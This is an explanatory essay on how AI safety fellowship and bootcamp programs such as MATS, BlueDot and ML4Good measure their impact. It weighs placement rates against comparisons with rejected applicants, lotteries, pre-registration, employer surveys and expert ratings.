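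A placement count makes this more tempting, since a large company with many vacancies can hire more alumni than a small nonprofit can. But pay and prestige would draw fellows to the companies anyway. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that most fellows in the extension were aiming for a leading AI company. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join one and did. In December 2024, 33% of the group were doing independent research, 22% were doing a PhD and 6% worked at technical safety organisations. MATS counted 61% as working full-time on AI safety, which equals the sum of those three groups. If they are the same people, only about a tenth of those counted had jobs at a technical safety organisation.

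Kidd said that 27% of MATS alumni working on AI safety do so at for-profit companies, or about 22% of all alumni. Adding the roughly 2% who work on making AI more capable brings the total to only about a quarter of alumni, which counts against the idea that MATS is mainly a recruitment service for AI companies.

Whether safety work at companies helps matters far more than the 2% of alumni who work on capabilities. If 80 of 100 alumni work on AI safety, 22 of them at companies, and two work on capabilities, then counting each safety job as plus one and each capabilities job as minus one gives a total of 78. Some critics think that safety teams mostly make dangerous companies look responsible. If company safety jobs also count as minus one, the total falls to 34. The placement rate is 80% in both cases. Kidd disagrees with these critics on balance but calls their concern valid.

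Scholl recruited people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's workshops, and his most obvious success went to work on capabilities at OpenAI. He calls such results "paradoxical impact", by analogy with drugs that occasionally have the opposite of their intended effect. His favourite example is the chemist Fritz Haber, who discovered how to mass-produce fertiliser, explosives and chemical weapons, and so may have both saved and killed millions of people.

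Scholl argues more generally that recruiters make large bets with little information. A single conversation can change someone's career, but the recruiter barely knows the person and has almost no control over what they do next. The people who are easiest to persuade may also be the most easily confused about strategy, and easy ways to increase the risk from AI may currently outnumber easy ways to reduce it. Scholl still thinks the workshops probably did more good than harm, and he was not judging MATS, which he says he knows little about.

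Scholl doesn't mention a metric, and what happened can be explained without one. The recruiters wanted more people to work on AI safety, and one person drew a different conclusion. A target for career changes could have made such mistakes more common by rewarding quick conversations with people who were easy to persuade. A target for placements in safety roles would at least have excluded this case, if someone had checked the person's job.

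Even a careful check depends on what people believe at the time. Kidd pointed out that OpenAI didn't yet have a bad reputation among safety researchers when Scholl was recruiting, and that some of the companies MATS alumni join today could later get one too. He wasn't sure what to do about this, beyond encouraging people to question their assumptions and be deliberate about their careers.

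## Measures that distort less

Most proposed replacements for the placement rate are meant to exclude people who would have found a job anyway. That requires estimating what fellows would have done without the program, and the easiest way to do so is to look at what rejected applicants did.

### Comparing fellows with near misses

Laura Thomas-Walters, the evaluation specialist who audited the 17 programs, proposes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* that they use regression discontinuity. This method suits any program that scores its applicants and admits those above a cutoff. People just above the cutoff and people just below it should be about equally able and motivated. If many more of those just above it later work in AI safety, the program is probably the reason.

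An evaluator would take the admission scores that a program already has on file and look up what each applicant was doing eighteen months after the decision. Thomas-Walters would count full-time work on AI safety as the main outcome and publications as a second one. LinkedIn and conference proceedings show most of this, so nobody has to answer a survey. The evaluator then plots the outcome against the score, fits one line to the rejected applicants and another to the admitted ones, and measures the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. Invented results for a program with a cutoff of 70 might look like this:

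| Admission score | Decision | Working full-time on AI safety after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | rejected | 25% |
| 65 | rejected | 35% |
| just below 70 | rejected | 45% |
| just above 70 | admitted | 60% |
| 75 | admitted | 70% |
| 80 | admitted | 80% |

If applicants are spread evenly over these scores, the program can report a placement rate of 70%, while 35% of the people it rejected are in the field. The rejected applicants had weaker prospects to begin with, so a plain comparison would overstate the program's effect by crediting it with half of its placements. Among applicants with scores near the cutoff, the gap in placement rates between those accepted and those rejected is 15 percentage points.

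Judging programs by this gap would remove much of the reward for creaming. In the earlier example with two types of applicant, admitting type A gave a much higher placement rate, but the program raised type A's chances of getting a job by only 10 percentage points, compared with 35 for type B.

Studying applicants' careers mainly requires an evaluator's time and some legal care. Applicants gave their details for an admissions decision, so a program needs their consent, or a documented legal justification, to use those details in a study. Thomas-Walters suggests adding a consent box to future application forms.

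Small cohorts are a more serious problem. LASR takes 12 to 16 fellows at a time and ARENA about 30. Suppose 60% of the 20 people just above the cutoff now work in the field, compared with 40% of the 20 just below it. The gap is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +50. With 200 people on each side, it would run from about 10 to 30. Thomas-Walters therefore wants programs to pool their data, even though a pooled result would not show which programs work.

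The estimate also applies only to people near the cutoff. No rejected applicant resembles the two or three outstanding participants who may produce most of a program's value. Thomas-Walters accepts this and says the result would help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but not necessarily whether the program should exist.

Another objection, from the person who selects participants for ML4Good, is that some programs admit by a fixed standard, so their cutoff isn't arbitrary. If 15 of 100 applicants meet the standard, the bootcamp takes 15, even if it could have taken 25. But the method can still work if people just above and just below the cutoff have similar prospects, and the same person expected the 15th and 16th candidates to differ little. A more serious problem would be staff raising the scores of borderline applicants they liked, because those just above the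 cutoff would then be better than those just below.

MATS would be awkward to study this way because scores determine only which applicants the mentors consider, and those who barely pass that cutoff are probably the least likely to be accepted. If one in ten of them got in, a 15-point effect on fellows would appear as a 1.5-point gap at the cutoff.

Competition for jobs can also make the gap too large. Suppose ten fellows and ten near misses want the same ten jobs, and without the program each group would get five. If the program helps the fellows get seven, the near misses get three and the gap is 40 points, but the field still fills only ten jobs.

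The gap between fellows and rejected applicants understates the effect of attending a fellowship, because people rejected by one program may attend another. In Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, 21.5% of alumni had done at least one other fellowship. The comparison therefore measures what a program adds beyond the available alternatives. This helps funders decide whether to fund that program, but it understates what fellowships achieve together.

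A program could game this measure too. One commenter on the audit pointed out that MATS could run the study privately with an AI model, then publish the result if it was flattering and ignore it otherwise. A program judged on the gap would also have less reason to recommend applicants it narrowly rejected to other fellowships, because each one who finds a job shrinks the gap.

### Two attempts at a better count

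Impact Academy made a rough comparison of this kind for Future Academy, a six-month program that introduced students and young professionals to effective altruism and ended in April 2023. According to Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective*, staff sent a survey to 30 of the strongest rejected applicants, leaving out people already deeply involved in the movement. They offered a $20 gift card, and 14 people replied.

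Among the fellows, 92% said they had changed their career plans in a way they expected to do more good. That is less remarkable given that 71% of the rejected applicants who replied said the same.

Staff also scored everyone's expected contribution and reported that the rejected applicants' total was about 40% lower. That figure overstates the gap, because they scaled up the 14 replies to match 21 fellows when the scores listed for the fellows cover 25 people. Per person, the gap is about 30%, and it would nearly disappear if one more of the 14 had received the top score. The staff called themselves "obviously biased" and suggested that several organisations share an outside evaluator.

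BlueDot Impact once tried to separate the people it influenced from those who would have entered the field anyway. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* looked up the participants in a course that had made 342 offers and cost about £440 per student. When BlueDot accepted them, 18 were already working on AI safety. A summary of the results, *2022 AI alignment course*, says that 105 more had started since, and that the course was probably responsible for about 20 of them. The course had also helped the other 85, but they were already interested in such careers.

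That works out at roughly £1,400 for each new person in the field, or £7,500 for each one the course brought in. The second figure is much more useful to a donor, but it depends on BlueDot's own judgment of which people the course brought in. Jamie Bernardi, who ran the course program, later wrote that because participants are already interested in the subject, "you'll never know the counterfactual".

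### Admission by lottery

The commenter who worried about private studies has a background in global health, where charities often test programs with randomised trials. This commenter suggested that MATS admit one cohort by lottery from its best applicants, then follow winners and losers for three to five years. The lottery would make the two groups similar, and the results would apply to everyone who entered it instead of only those near a cutoff.

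Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that every cohort matters because there may be only a few years until human-level AI, and that slightly worse fellows would waste top mentors' time. He first took the proposal as a test of how MATS selects people. When the commenter explained that it would test the program's effect, Kidd still expected limited benefits, such as a better idea of how fellowships compare with academic grants. The commenter thought MATS would learn more. It might find, for example, that fellows get more jobs than the applicants who lost out but not better ones, or that fewer fellows go on to make AI more capable.

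The commenter also disliked the idea that the best applicant could lose a place by chance. Another reader disagreed, because they thought that ranking the top applicants is mostly noise anyway, so a lottery would be fair if MATS announced it beforehand. MATS could even give the losers a certificate saying that they had qualified.

MATS could run a lottery without assigning weak applicants to unwilling mentors. Each of 100 mentors could name two applicants they would be equally happy to take, and a coin toss could decide between them. That would give 100 winners and 100 losers, enough to estimate a difference in employment to within about 14 percentage points. Mentors with a clear favourite could opt out, though the result would then be less informative about the most exceptional fellows. A lottery for 20 places would have a margin of error of about 30 points, so MATS would have to repeat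 it over several cohorts.

Some training providers have accepted this trade. The World Bank's *Decoding bootcamps* reports a randomised trial of coding bootcamps in Medellín, Colombia, and focus groups in Beirut and Nairobi. The researchers chose their methods partly based on whether they could find enough participants and how established the local bootcamps were.

Thomas-Walters thought Kidd's urgency was a reason to use old admissions data, which would not require any mentor to take a different fellow. It would also avoid a long wait, because applicants MATS accepted or rejected before June 2025 have already passed the eighteen-month mark.

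### Deciding beforehand what counts

All of these comparisons still let people choose a flattering definition after seeing the results. One suggestion in the discussion was to publish the definitions and planned analysis, with a timestamp, before anyone sees the data. Someone who doesn't know who attended would then decide which jobs count as AI safety work.

This costs very little and deals directly with the freedom to choose when and whom to count, which the job training centres had only in part. Keeping the coder from knowing who did the fellowship would take some effort, because many fellows list it on LinkedIn. An assistant could copy out only each person's current job for the coder.

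A program can still steer toward a definition set in advance. Job centres knew the 13-week date beforehand and helped people stay employed until it passed. A program could also choose an easy definition at the start, such as any job at an organisation that mentions AI safety.

ML4Good took some steps to reduce distortion in its impact assessment. It reported a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and tried to estimate outcomes for alumni who didn't reply to the survey. It settled its outcome measures before sending out the survey, but not before the bootcamps took place. ML4Good says it will try to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

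A comparison group could greatly change the estimated cost per outcome. An ML4Good bootcamp costs about €30,000 on average and takes about 20 people. If five of them later found safety jobs, each placement would cost €6,000. If four of the five would have found safety jobs anyway, the bootcamp would have caused only one placement, at a cost of €30,000. ML4Good interviews about 40 people for those 20 places and runs about 12 bootcamps a year, so it should have about 240 rejected interviewees each year to compare with participants.

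### Asking employers

Comparisons between applicants can't show whether an employer would have filled the job just as well with someone else. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire an alumnus, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the alumnus hadn't applied. The audit found no program that had published anything on this. The nearest example came from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases in which its headhunting led an organisation to hire someone it wasn't otherwise considering.

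A reader who asked how to evaluate career courses proposed a more ambitious measure. An evaluator would estimate how many months of searching an employer saved by hiring an alumnus, and how much better the alumnus was than the next candidate, then put a value on both. Thomas-Walters was wary of converting the months saved into money at such an early stage because the calculation needs so many assumptions.

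The short version would take each employer a few minutes, and it would reduce the credit for sending strong candidates to jobs that already attract plenty of them. The answers may be too generous, however, because managers who have just chosen the alumnus over the runner-up are likely to think they chose well. They may also want to stay on good terms with a program that screens candidates for them for free. An outside evaluator should therefore ask about every hire in a given period, including people who attended no program, and keep the answers confidential.

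Thomas-Walters would also collect data on how long vacancies stay open and how often employers readvertise them. These figures would show which jobs are hard to fill, and a single program could do little to improve them for its own benefit.

### Expert ratings of research

None of these methods distinguishes a good safety researcher from a mediocre one with the same job title. One commenter suggested that a panel of experts rate the research that fellows produce by the end of a program. This would reward research depth, which a placement rate does not measure, but only if experts can recognise promising work early.

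*Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023), an essay by the safety researcher LawrenceC, describes an anonymous senior colleague's ratings of 60 junior people whom the colleague had met before 2021. The colleague guessed how promising each person had seemed at the time, then rated how promising they seemed now. On a ten-point scale, the average change was 0.05 and the standard deviation was 1.37.

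The ratings were therefore about right on average but often wrong about individuals. If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, half of the ratings changed by more than 0.9 points and one in seven by at least two. Those are large changes when most ratings were between 5 and 8.

The colleague didn't take the figures too seriously, having reconstructed the first ratings from memory. Knowing how someone's career turned out may have pulled the remembered rating toward the current one, in which case first impressions were even less reliable than the figures suggest. The colleague had also judged people from a meeting. A panel that reads a finished paper has far more evidence, so these data count more against quick impressions than against expert review.

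More contact doesn't remove the uncertainty, though. Beth Barnes, who then ran the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, told LawrenceC that she made hiring decisions with very little confidence, even after extended work trials. How fast someone will improve matters most, and it is harder to judge than current skill. How well people did also seemed to depend on how much attention Barnes had given them.

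Thomas-Walters uses the 60 ratings to argue that applicants near a cutoff are nearly interchangeable, but admissions data are more direct evidence. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* found that reviewers' scores explained 16% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in one cohort and 18% in another. The samples were small (86 and 59 fellows) and included only people who got in, which makes the scores look less informative than they are.

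Ratings that are unreliable for one person can still be useful for a whole cohort. If each rating has an error of 1.37 points and the errors are independent, the average for 30 fellows has an error of only 0.25. But errors that experts share don't average out. A panel that prefers experiments to theory would mark down every theorist, and fellows would soon learn to choose projects the panel likes. The panel would also take up senior researchers' time, which the field has very little of. If three experts each spent two hours on every one of 120 projects, they would use 720 hours.

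### Following people for longer

Kidd says that the most valuable results of MATS, such as new organisations, leading roles and field-defining research, usually appear 6 to 18 months after the program. Thomas-Walters would check results 18 months after the admissions decision. If a 12-week program starts three months after that decision, the check would come only a year after the program ends and would miss some of the results Kidd describes. Impact Academy notes that 80,000 Hours found a median delay of two years for its most valuable career changes.

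Checking outcomes later would help programs whose fellows need time to learn, and would reduce the reward for hurrying people into jobs. But the results would arrive too late for many funding decisions, and they can hide the main benefit MATS aims for, which is getting people into safety work sooner. Suppose fellows start safety jobs six months after the admissions decision and similar applicants start after twelve. A check at eighteen months would find both groups in safety jobs, so the program would appear to have had no effect.

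The remedy is to record when each person started. Thomas-Walters told Kidd that the time to a first job would be easy to compare between participants and rejected applicants, and that this measure suits a program meant to get people into the field sooner. Used alone, however, it would reward programs for placing people as fast as possible. An evaluator could also check after three years whether people are still in the field and what they have produced.

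### What funders could change

Programs have limited reason to collect better data if funders don't ask for it. Coefficient Giving found that applicants to its careers fund monitored their outcomes in very different ways, and it is considering an internal project to set and share clearer standards. Common definitions would make it harder for programs to choose denominators that make their results look better, and would let evaluators combine data from small cohorts. Kairos is building Talent Commons, a database of participants and job applicants who consent to share their information. This database could supply much of the data.

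A common standard also makes it easier for funders to rank programs by a single number, which increases the pressure on programs to raise that number. It would be safer to standardise how programs define and collect data on several outcomes without combining them into a score.

Someone who has worked on evaluation for Manifund wished that Coefficient Giving would publish its internal analyses of grants above $10 million. Thomas-Walters also wanted to see the funder's unpublished work on MATS, so that programs could learn from one another. Publication would let outsiders check the reasoning and show programs which claims their funder doesn't believe. But one reader wondered whether revealing how the funder decides might corrupt the process, since applicants would learn what to emphasise. Staff might also write less frankly about grantees. Publishing the analysis a year or two after the decision,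 without comments on individuals, would reduce both problems.

Longer grants would give programs more time to show results. A program with one year of funding must report before most of its alumni have had time to do anything important, while one with four years could wait for eighteen-month results from its first two or three cohorts. The funder would have to accept supporting a weak program for longer, or keep the right to stop early if something went badly wrong. Programs might also still rush to show results in the final year, much as job centres rushed to close cases in June.

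Funders could also promise to use outcome data only for learning, and decide on renewals by other means. Programs would find it hard to believe that a grantmaker would ignore evidence that a program made no difference. If an outside evaluator instead combined the data from ten programs and gave funders only the overall result, no program could do much for its own grant by improving its figures. The evaluator could send each program its own results privately. Funders could no longer use the data to identify the worst program, so they would still need site visits, references and their own reading of the research.

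### More measurement or more judgement

The commenter from global health thought the lack of public evidence was close to neglectful and that programs should at least follow up rejected applicants. Someone replied that programs at this stage obviously work and should stop worrying about whether they do. This person would pick a short-term performance metric and hire a talented manager with an incentive to raise it. A program that did this would have the incentive problem that critics fear, with no independent check on whether the metric still measured anything useful.

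Kidd's position is more moderate. He said that an independent analysis by a capable team would clearly be better than one by a grantmaker, and that he would fund an AI safety equivalent of the charity evaluator GiveWell if that weren't an obvious conflict of interest. But he questions whether such a team exists. The benefit that matters is a lower risk of catastrophe, and he thinks short-term proxies for it could be badly misleading. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. Safety researchers still disagree about whether developing it did more good than harm, and statistical skill won't resolve that disagreement.

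Others replied that few people in the field are trained in impact evaluation. One added that Coefficient Giving must have some criteria if it assesses programs at all, so it could at least write them down before each study.

Both sides are right about different parts of the problem. An evaluator needs little knowledge of alignment to study whether a fellowship gets people into safety jobs who would otherwise have done something else, because that is an ordinary empirical question. The value of those jobs is a matter of judgement. A funder should consider both. Bringing ten extra people into the field doesn't justify a grant if the funder thinks their research is useless. Even a funder who admires the research should want to know whether the fellowship really added ten people or only one.

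Hiring an outside evaluator doesn't guarantee independence either. Arb estimated that 5–10% of AI Safety Camp's participants became safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment and could comment on it before publication, and Arb disclosed that its directors were alumni of the camp.
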